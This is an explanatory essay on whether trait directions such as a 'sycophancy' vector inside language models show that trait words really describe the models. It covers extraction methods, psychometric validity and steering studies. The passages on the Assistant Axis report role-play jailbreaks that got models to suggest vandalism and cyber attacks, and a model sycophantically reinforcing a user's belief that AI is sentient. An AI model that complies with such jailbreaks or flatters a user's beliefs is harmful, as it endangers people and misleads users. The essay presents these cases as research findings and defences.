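# Do Trait Directions Inside Language Models Show That Trait Words Describe Them?

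## How researchers find a trait direction in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People describe chatbots built on such models with words they normally use for other people, such as "sycophantic" or "honest". Since about 2023, researchers have looked inside models for something that corresponds to these words. They usually compare a model's internal activity while it writes answers that show a trait with its activity while it writes answers that do not. The difference is a trait direction, a direction in the space of the model's internal states that researchers label with the trait word. If they add more of the sycophancy direction while the model writes, its answers usually become more sycophantic.

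If the label "sycophancy" is right for a direction, a developer could use that direction to measure sycophancy while a model runs, and to reduce it. Whether the label is right depends partly on how researchers found the direction.

### Activations, layers and the idea that directions carry meaning

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Two components in each layer add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's list separately. The "post-MLP residual stream" is the running total after both components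 have added their results.

The list of numbers at one layer and one token is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where geometry works in much the same way. A direction in that space is an arrow, described by how much to add to or subtract from each number.

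The usual reason for thinking that a direction can have a meaning is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model stores a concept as a direction, and that the concept is present in an activation to the degree that the activation lies far along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at once. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept.

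Some of the evidence comes from early systems that turned single words into vectors, in which the step from "men" to "women" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats this example in support of the hypothesis for today's models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports a theoretical argument that next-token prediction, together with the kind of solution that the standard training algorithm tends to reach, pushes a model toward linear storage.

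The linear representation hypothesis is still a hypothesis, and much interpretability research assumes it without testing it. Models seem to arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims that researchers treat as one. Even if all of these claims were true, they would apply only to the concepts a model uses, and "sycophantic" might not be one of them.

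### The contrastive recipe, followed for sycophancy

Most researchers now find trait directions with a method from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, which called the directions persona vectors. Two later papers restate the method in detail and reuse it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 240 traits to map the range of characters a model can play, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies it to 53 traits.

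Researchers start by describing the trait in ordinary English. Zeng and colleagues describe the high end of sycophancy as deferring too much to the user's views, agreeing regardless of the evidence, and avoiding honest pushback. They describe the low end as keeping to accurate positions and disagreeing respectfully.

A strong language model then turns the description into an experiment. Lu and colleagues print the template they gave it, which asks for three things in one reply. The first is five pairs of instructions, one commanding the trait and the other its opposite. For "impolite", the template's example pairs an order to be harsh with an order to stay respectful. An invented pair for sycophancy might be "Agree with whatever the user believes" and "Tell the user plainly when the evidence is against them". The second is 40 questions that could bring out the trait without asking for it.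 One of Zeng and colleagues' questions for sycophancy invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower. The third is a scoring prompt for a judge, another language model that will grade the answers. The same model writes all three from the same description, which raises the worry that the procedure is circular.

Next, the model under study answers questions with one of the instructions placed before each conversation. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 answers for the positive version of each trait and 2,400 for the negative. The judge reads each question and answer and returns a score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or "refusal" if the model declined to answer.

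Lu and colleagues then filtered the traits, keeping one if at least ten prompt pairs differed by 50 points or more. Each trait had only five pairs of instructions, so the count of ten presumably treats each question asked under a pair as a separate case. That is a low threshold given thousands of answers. Their later analysis has 240 components for two of the three models and 239 for the third, so hardly any traits failed. Passing the filter shows little more than that the model can act out the trait on command.

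The scores depend on which model acts as judge. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in Chen and colleagues' work. Both graded the same answers, written by a third model, for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Their scores rose and fell in similar ways, which gives some reassurance about the choice of judge. But gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models Zeng and colleagues studied, and in that case it graded its own answers, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

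Now the subtraction. For each answer, average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer, which gives one vector per answer. Then

v = (average over the answers that show the trait) − (average over the answers that do not).

This is the difference of means, and v is the trait direction. The last step is steering. While the model writes, at the chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation h with

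h + αv,

where α is a number that sets the dose. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the other way. Zeng and colleagues tried doses from 0 to 2.5, and sycophancy was among the traits that rose most.

Doses are hard to compare across papers. Zeng and colleagues multiply the difference between the two averages by α, so α = 1 moves an activation by the whole distance between them. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, first scale the vector to length one, and their largest dose, 3, is between a sixth and a half of that distance. Relative to the distance, Zeng and colleagues' top dose is five to fifteen times stronger. Xu and Sun also take their activations from the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the instruction but not yet written anything, whereas Lu and colleagues average over the answer, as the model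 carries the instruction out.

The method can also fail at the start. When the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples. Without those examples, researchers can't do the subtraction that gives the direction.

### The same steps with two numbers

Suppose each activation had only two entries, though real ones have thousands. Three sycophantic answers give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with average (5, 2). Three answers without the trait give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with average (1, 1). The trait direction is the first average minus the second, v = (4, 1).

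A new answer that is not sycophantic might have the activation h = (1, 2). Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 3), which is one of the sycophantic points. With α = 2.5, it moves to (11, 4.5). No earlier answer had a first entry above 6, so the later layers receive an input unlike any they have received before. This is why strong steering often ruins the text.

Researchers also use the direction to measure activations. They multiply an activation by v entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the length of v (the square root of 17, about 4.1). The result, called the projection, is the activation's position along the arrow. It is about 5.3 for the sycophantic average and 1.2 for the other. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If flattery had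 the direction (3, 3), its cosine with v would be 0.86. That would be unremarkable in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions two random arrows nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so 0.86 would be far higher than expected by chance.

Suppose the first number tracks agreement with the user and the second tracks enthusiasm of tone. Agreement is the larger entry in v, but the enthusiasm entry is 1 because the sycophantic answers were, on average, a little more enthusiastic. Steering with v will therefore raise both, and a judge that scores only sycophancy will not record the rise in enthusiasm. This calculation also doesn't show whether enthusiasm is part of sycophancy or only tends to occur with it.

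Subtracting the means removes whatever the two sets of examples share. Both sets use the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels, but anything else that changes with the instruction remains. Xu and Sun give the example of instructions to reason like a Kantian or like a utilitarian. Compared with a neutral instruction, each tells the model both to apply *some* ethical theory and to apply that particular one. The difference of means combines the two effects under a single name. Ideally, the paired examples would differ only in the one concept, but paired instructions written in English rarely differ so narrowly.

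### Probes and sparse autoencoders

There are two other common ways to find a trait direction. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict whether an answer shows the trait. In the example above, a probe might add the first number to half the second and classify the answer as sycophantic if the total exceeds 3.5. This rule classifies all six answers correctly. The weights, here (1, 0.5), are again a list as long as the activation, so one can draw them as an arrow.

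A probe's label comes from its training examples, which a person or a judge model has already sorted into sycophantic and not sycophantic. The probe learns whatever rule reproduces that sorting. If it does this accurately, the model's activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information.

Yao and colleagues caution that a probe's weights and a difference of means are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores them the same way. If the second number is recorded on a scale that doubles every value, the trait direction (4, 1) becomes (4, 2), but the probe's weights must change from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.25) to give the same verdicts. The difference of means represents a movement through the space, while the probe's weights represent a way of reading positions in it. Converting one into the other requires an extra assumption about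 how to measure lengths and angles there, which researchers often make without comment. Xu and Sun, for instance, build steering vectors from the same contrast in three ways, using the mean difference, the main axis along which the differences vary, and the weights of a classifier.

With a sparse autoencoder, the third route, nobody names a trait at the outset. Researchers take a huge number of activations from ordinary text and train a second, smaller network to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

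h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each W is a direction in the stock, and nearly all the x's are zero for any given activation. The directions are called features. The stock is far larger than the number of entries in an activation, because of a further conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, that models squeeze in more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the arrows overlap. Only when training is over does a person, or more often another language model, read the passages on which a feature was most active and write a label for it. The trait word therefore comes last, although it still comes from somebody's reading.

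This partly avoids the worry about circularity, but the breakdown into features isn't unique. For example, with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (5, 2) is both 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) and 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1). Both versions are exact and use two features, so the choice between them depends on a preference built into the training. Yao and colleagues note that requiring few active features reduces this ambiguity but doesn't generally remove it. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), growing evidence also suggests that sparse autoencoders often do worse in practice than simpler linear methods.

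### What psychologists ask of a trait measure

Psychologists faced the same problem with questionnaires decades before model researchers faced it with vectors. They can't observe anxiety-proneness directly, so they infer it from test answers, sweating palms and friends' reports. Such an attribute is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. The question of construct validity arises whenever there is no single accepted measure to check the test against, as is the case for sycophancy.

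Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating needs no interpretation, but claiming that X measures anxiety-proneness does, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is (.45), with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking (.55) and with an established anxiety scale (.68). It is almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Confidence that X measures anxiety-proneness comes from the whole pattern, including the lack of correlation where the theory predicts none.

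They also accepted that a measure can start from a crude guide. The notion of temperature began with things that felt hot to the touch. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with touch, and later trusted the readings over touch when the two disagreed. A trait word could likewise be a crude guide that leads to a better measure.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that some of what it records comes from the method. To separate the two, a researcher needs to measure several traits, each by several methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The methods must really differ, because agreement between two near-copies of one test shows only that the test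 is reliable. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure responds more to its own trait than to neighbouring ones. A measure can fail if it agrees too closely with measures it was meant to differ from.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the scores depended more on the method than on the trait. In a 1936 study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at .23 to .31, no more strongly than with tests of ordinary mental alertness, which gave little reason to think the test measured a separate ability.

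Convergent and discriminant validation carry over fairly directly to language models, where the methods are contrasting instructions, probes, sparse autoencoder features and observation of behaviour. Convergent evidence for a sycophancy direction would be a second method, using different prompts or none, that found the same direction. Discriminant evidence would be that steering along it raises sycophancy more than it raises politeness or enthusiasm. Calling a direction inside a model "sycophancy" is new in that it identifies a construct with something internal. Cronbach and Meehl expected that constructs would hardly ever be physiological, and they called attempts to identify them with entities from sciences such as neuroanatomy a minor sort of claim.

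### Four views

On the confirming view, trait directions show that trait words name something real inside a language model, because a direction found using a trait word predicts and controls the behaviour that the word describes. On the correlate view, the direction is a by-product of the contrasting prompts used to find it, and its effect on behaviour is no evidence that the word fits the model. On the revisionary view, the model has real internal structure, but that structure does not match ordinary trait words, so researchers should split, redefine or drop them. Interpretationists think that "sycophantic" is true of a model if the word belongs to the best way of predicting and making sense of what the model does, whatever its internal structure.

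## The case that trait directions confirm trait descriptions

People who call a colleague sycophantic usually mean more than that he has agreed with them a lot so far. They mean that something in him makes him agree, and that it will make him agree next week too. On the confirming view, researchers have found something like this inside language models. For sycophancy, the argument runs:

1. If "sycophantic" names an internal cause of a model's behaviour, the model has an internal variable that is active when its answers are sycophantic, makes them more or less sycophantic when researchers manipulate it, keeps working in situations unlike the ones researchers used to find it, and predicts sycophantic answers the model has yet to give.
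2. The sycophancy direction meets these conditions.
3. A direction would be unlikely to meet all of them if the word did not name a real cause.
4. So "sycophantic" probably names a real cause inside the model.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Without it, the argument would be like diagnosing flu from a fever, which many other illnesses also cause. The conditions in step 1 help to rule out other explanations. A direction that is active during sycophantic answers could be a by-product that the model never uses, so researchers manipulate it to see whether the answers change. A direction that works only with the original prompts could reflect their wording, so researchers try it on new ones. And if the direction predicts answers that nobody has seen yet, researchers can't have chosen its label to fit them.

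### Why asking the model is not enough

A simpler way to learn whether a model is sycophantic or cautious would be to give it a personality questionnaire. Earlier studies had found that models' answers don't match their behaviour, but those studies used questionnaires written for people, so the human trait words might have caused the mismatch. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

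Contreras gave each questionnaire item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks, as the grouping was nearly the same in each half of the data and items for the same trait agreed closely.

To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each from every model. 151 people rated 300 of these answers for the same five traits, and a panel of three language models rated all 2,500. Across the 25 models, the human ratings correlated with the panel's at .51 on average. The questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlation, because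 the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78.

Questionnaire scores and people's ratings disagreed most clearly on guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, yet the two measures correlated at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below the average model on the questionnaire, while people rated it slightly above average. Only verbosity showed much agreement (a correlation of .40), and its confidence interval included zero.

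Twenty-five models is a small sample, and 20 requests may not have brought out every trait. Part of the gap may also come from the survey format, because items that asked models to choose between courses of action ranked the models quite differently from items that asked for agreement with a statement. Still, the study makes it hard to justify a trait word by pointing to a model's description of itself. Researchers could watch the model's behaviour instead, as the raters did, so the study doesn't show that they need to look inside it. Trait directions are attractive because they might help in situations nobody has tried yet, where there is no behaviour to watch.

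For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores correlated at .53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The evidence for a difference is weak (p = .04, in a single test). If it holds up, language models may share an idea of responsiveness that people don't. A trait direction could then reflect that idea, because researchers use language-model judges to sort the answers they build directions from.

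### Manipulation as evidence that something is real

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we should believe in the things we can manipulate. According to the London Review of Books' review of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, he had given little thought to whether unobservable particles were real until a friend described an experiment on a tiny niobium ball. The experimenters were looking for free quarks, and they changed the ball's electric charge by spraying it with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

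His considered version requires more than spraying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, Hacking worried that changing the charge on a ball involves only one property of the electron. He preferred the example of Peggy II, an electron source whose builders relied on several well-understood properties of electrons to investigate something else, the weak nuclear force. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), Hacking calls entities used this way "instruments not for thinking but for doing".

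Steering resembles spraying electrons, because researchers can use a sycophancy direction to change a model's answers without a theory of how the model produces sycophancy. Hacking's argument doesn't require such a theory. Miller explains in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that Hacking thought we could know a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass, charge and spin, while remaining sceptical of full theories about them.

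The comparison is limited because the existence of directions, unlike that of electrons, was never in question. Any list of 4,096 numbers is a direction, and adding a large enough random one will also change what a model writes. So the disputed claim is that the model has its own variable along the direction, which its later layers use. Steering with the sycophancy direction and then scoring sycophancy gives limited support for this claim, because it relies on one property, like changing the charge on the niobium ball. Researchers would come closer to Peggy II if they used a direction to investigate or control something other than the trait that defined it.

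Philosophers also disagree about what kind of argument Hacking gave. He denied that physicists infer that electrons exist from the success of their experiments, since they already assume this when they design the equipment. Reiner and Pierson (1995) reply that his argument still depends on inference to the best explanation, which he hoped to avoid. Miller thinks the argument can be read this way and has some force when it is, because our success in using electrons would be a miracle if there were none. The confirming view doesn't need to avoid this kind of inference, since step 3 already relies on it. But its defenders have to show that a real trait explains the success of steering better than the rival explanations do.

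Theories of causation also support the confirming view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes theories that treat causes as ways to manipulate their effects. On James Woodward's version, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A barometer's needle predicts storms, but moving it by hand doesn't bring one on, so the needle doesn't cause them. Steering is like moving the needle by hand, except that the model's answers do change. This is good evidence that something in the added vector causes the change, but weaker evidence that the named trait does, since a single vector can move several variables at once.

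Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, connects explanation with invariance, which means that a relationship holds under some range of interventions, though not necessarily all. So a trait direction could be a real cause even if steering with it stops working at high doses. But if steering works only in a narrow range of situations, the direction is less like a trait, which ought to show up in many.

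### Whether personality directions carry over

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested this for the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano, but strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the ruthless patriarch of *Succession*. The researchers turned the model's explanations of its answers into character descriptions, then had it answer ordinary questions in line with each description. They used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait.

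When the researchers instructed the model with adjectives associated with one end of a trait or the other, the activations separated cleanly along the direction for that trait, best in the middle to late layers. The adjectives were not part of the questionnaire, so the directions carried over to new material, which supports the confirming view. However, each prompt contained the adjective itself, so the direction might track the meaning of a word the model has just read.

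Steering gave weaker results. In one test the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices from one set to the other, but five of the ten statements came from the original questionnaire, so the test was only partly new. When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect. It also made little difference to open-ended answers, although the researchers judged these by reading them, not by scoring them.

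The steering method may partly explain this result. Frising and Balcells steered with regression weights, which, like a probe's weights, may be better for measuring activations than for changing them. They also changed activations only at the last token before the model began to write. Zeng and colleagues, who steered with a difference of means, did raise sycophancy in written answers. Together, these results support the claim that manipulating some trait directions changes behaviour, but they don't show that the effect persists when the prompt pushes the model the other way.

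### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests, though mainly on a direction that no ordinary trait word describes. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as jester, hive or consultant. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on.

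Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It ordered the roles almost identically in all three models (correlations above .92). When a model answered without playing a role, its activations lay near the consultants' end. The second direction ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma. The third differed more between models.

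Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with their 240 trait directions. Four to seven directions accounted for 70% of the variation among them, and the first ran roughly from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. This is a problem for the view that each trait word names a separate variable, but less of a problem for the confirming view in general, because human trait words also cluster. Psychologists derived the Big Five from those clusters.

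The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as its usual self, minus the average over the roles it fully plays. To test the effect of steering along this axis, they gave each model a role close to its usual one, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually still identified themselves as AI systems, but when steered away from the Assistant end, they more often identified as the character. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed when steered to have been born in São Paulo. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

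The researchers also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. They succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the harmful question. Steering toward the Assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers. When Llama was told to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks without steering and boycotts with it. Steering therefore changed the help the model gave as well as how it described itself. A language model judged how harmful the answers were, but here it agreed with a human on 92% of 200 samples.

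The axis also works outside chat. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base versions, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that makes them assistants. When the base models continued the words "My job is to", steering toward the Assistant end made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the structure was at least partly there before assistant training, and it influences text that involves no instructions. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a direction can carry over to new situations.

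To test whether position along the axis predicts harmful replies, the researchers began 2,750 conversations by giving Qwen, Llama or Gemma a role and an unrelated question, and measured where the model's first answer fell on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The position of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful replies at .39 to .52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. The correlation is moderate, and it doesn't by itself show that the position causes the harm, because the role prompt affects both.

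Restraining the activations gives better evidence of a cause. In a method the researchers call activation capping, they replace each activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, h·v is the activation's position along it and τ is the lowest position they allow. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. An activation at position 8 stays as it is, because the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0. An activation at position 3 moves up to 5, because the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2 times v adds 2v. Capping thus affects only activations that have drifted too far from the Assistant.

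Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. But capping also helped in separate conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced of a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called the user a "pioneer". Given the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

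This comes close to what Hacking asked for, since the researchers used the axis to study and prevent something other than the role-play that defined it. It is less clear that the axis measures the kind of lasting tendency a trait word is supposed to describe. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help but drifted away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A defender of trait words could say that the trait is the tendency to return. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker, and a few ordinary how-to questions brought it back into its usual range.

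### From a real variable to the right word

Even if the Assistant Axis is a real variable in these models, that doesn't confirm any particular trait word, because Lu and colleagues found the axis by comparing roles and then named it. When they compared it with their trait directions, the order made sense, with transparent, grounded and flexible toward the Assistant end and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic toward the other. But their steering and capping experiments moved activations along the axis, so the causal results are about the axis, not those words.

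Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, points out that Hacking's position presupposes that we can refer to unobservable things independently of our theories about them. A causal theory of reference would make this possible, because it holds that "electron" refers to whatever causes the effects that led physicists to use the word. Physicists could then keep talking about electrons while changing their minds about what electrons are. A defender of the confirming view can likewise treat "sycophancy" as a name for whatever inside the model produces sycophantic answers. This is the most defensible form of the view, because it could still be true if our description of sycophancy turned out to be partly wrong.

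It does require that those answers have one main cause, and Qwen's conversation about AI sentience gives some reason for doubt. Lu and colleagues describe the uncapped replies as "sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs", and they prevented those replies by limiting movement along the Assistant Axis, which they did not build from examples of sycophancy. If a broad variable like this accounts for much of a model's sycophancy, part of the sycophancy direction's effect may come from its overlap with that variable. Researchers could test this by removing the part of the sycophancy direction that lies along the Assistant Axis, steering with the remainder, and measuring how much of the effect is left.

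## The case that trait directions are only correlates of the words

If part of the sycophancy direction turned out to be the Assistant Axis, the rest might still be sycophancy. Defenders of the correlate view have a more basic doubt, because they expect researchers to find a sycophancy direction in any capable language model, even one that never flatters anyone.

People who hold this view point to how models learn. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, including a great deal about flatterers, bullies and liars. To predict what a flatterer in a novel will say next, a model needs some representation of flattery. Prompts that contrast flattery with plain speaking will then pick out that representation, however the model itself usually answers. The direction would show that the model has learned what the word means, but a model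 can learn that without being a flatterer, just as a novelist can write a convincing coward without being one.

### The argument from ease of extraction

Researchers who extract such directions accept much of this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They add that researchers could extract many other concepts in a similar way, including hunger and physical soreness, which "do not readily apply to a language model". A hunger direction wouldn't show that Claude was hungry, and by the same reasoning, a sycophancy direction alone doesn't show that a model is sycophantic.

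*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested when trait directions appear. It used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. A model at that stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described an evil character named Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. They did the same for sycophantic, impolite and humorous versions of Alex. Directions that could steer the model first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Results varied by trait, and steering for humour barely worked even at the end. But these directions came from passages about Alex, before anyone had trained the model to be an assistant with a character of its own.

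The recipe also works for words that hardly anyone would use to describe a character. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, applied it to 20 concepts, including "evil" and "sycophantic" but also "maritime" (constantly using nautical terms) and "Golden Gate-centric" (bringing the bridge into every topic). They searched for the best layer and steering strength for each concept. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the concept and from 0 to 100 for coherence, and the researchers averaged the two scores. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept would therefore get 50.

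| Concept | Best score, Gemma 3 27B | Best score, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| Cryptographic | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Sycophantic | 84.8 | 67.6 |
| Golden Gate-centric | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Evil | 79.8 | 59.9 |

Steering worked better for "maritime" than for "sycophantic" in both models. This matters because evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the recipe gives a steerable direction for 95% of the traits a model has and 90% of the traits it lacks. Finding a steerable direction for "sycophantic" should then raise a 50% estimate that the model is sycophantic to only about 51%.

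The recipe fails for some words. Zeng and colleagues called a trait intractable if the unsteered model scored below 70 on it and steering added no more than 10 points, or if they couldn't build a direction at all. One of their 53 traits was intractable in Qwen3-8B and six were in gpt-oss-20b, counting evil, for which gpt-oss-20b had refused to write examples. The researchers then took an evil direction from a further-trained version of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model. The original model gave evil answers, although some refusals remained in the reasoning it writes before answering. This result supports the correlate view because the direction worked in a model that had refused to act evil on request.

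Their results also show why a large steering effect is weak evidence that a model has a trait. Steering added most to hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models rarely showed without it. For nine traits of a diligent agent, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, both models already scored at least 70, and steering added only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. This is partly because a score near the top of a scale can't rise much, so the largest effects will tend to come from traits the model wasn't showing beforehand.

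### Other explanations of a successful steering result

If steering with a sycophancy direction raises a model's sycophancy scores, the vector may have strengthened an internal cause of sycophancy. But it may also have changed the tone of the answers, led the model to play a role, or made certain words or answer formats more likely.

Tone is a plausible explanation because sycophantic answers are usually warm, and a judge may mistake warmth for agreement. The same could happen with evil and rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their evil and impolite directions changed in parallel during pretraining, and suspect that the model's representations of the two are intertwined. Directions can also pick up associations that have little to do with a trait's definition. According to *PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering vectors for personality, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless"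 are similar, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

The second possibility is that the direction partly reflects playing a part. The positive examples in the usual recipe come from a model told to display the trait, so the difference of means may include something like "perform a character". Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly tested this by eliciting evil through descriptions of a character named Alex, dialogues involving Alex, and narration about Alex. Directions from each kind of text raised evil scores by about 10 to 13 points on average across all three kinds, from a baseline below 2, so the direction isn't tied to one kind of prompt. But every version portrays a character, so the test can't separate evil from the portrayal of someone evil.

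A vector could also work by making trait-related words more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives this explanation some support. Billa used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which word it would already predict there. Across 24 families of factual concepts and five models, steering worked better where these early predictions were more accurate (rank correlations of .86 to .91), that is, where the concept already lined up with the model's output vocabulary. These were one-word completions, such as naming a continent, so the result may not carry over to traits. Billa also reports a separate demonstration in which a direction for refusing requests worked from a middle layer, where the factual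 concepts couldn't be steered in the model Billa mainly studied.

The evidence about answer format comes from studies that used multiple-choice questions, and those studies also measured how often steering fails.

### How often steering fails

If a direction were the internal cause of a trait, adding more of it should strengthen the trait in answers to nearly every question. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to check this question by question. The researchers used two older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and 40 datasets, most of them about personality or attitudes. Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the trait. They measured how strongly the model favoured the matching answer over the other when they added the direction at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.

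Steering worked on average for many datasets, but its effect varied widely from question to question. In several datasets it pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers randomised whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, yet the model was easier to steer in one dataset when the label was B, and in another when it was A. Some datasets showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". In many datasets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

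Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to steer well in both models (rank correlation .77) and concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset. This fits the correlate view, because if the questions largely determine how well a direction works, its success is weaker evidence about the character of the particular model.

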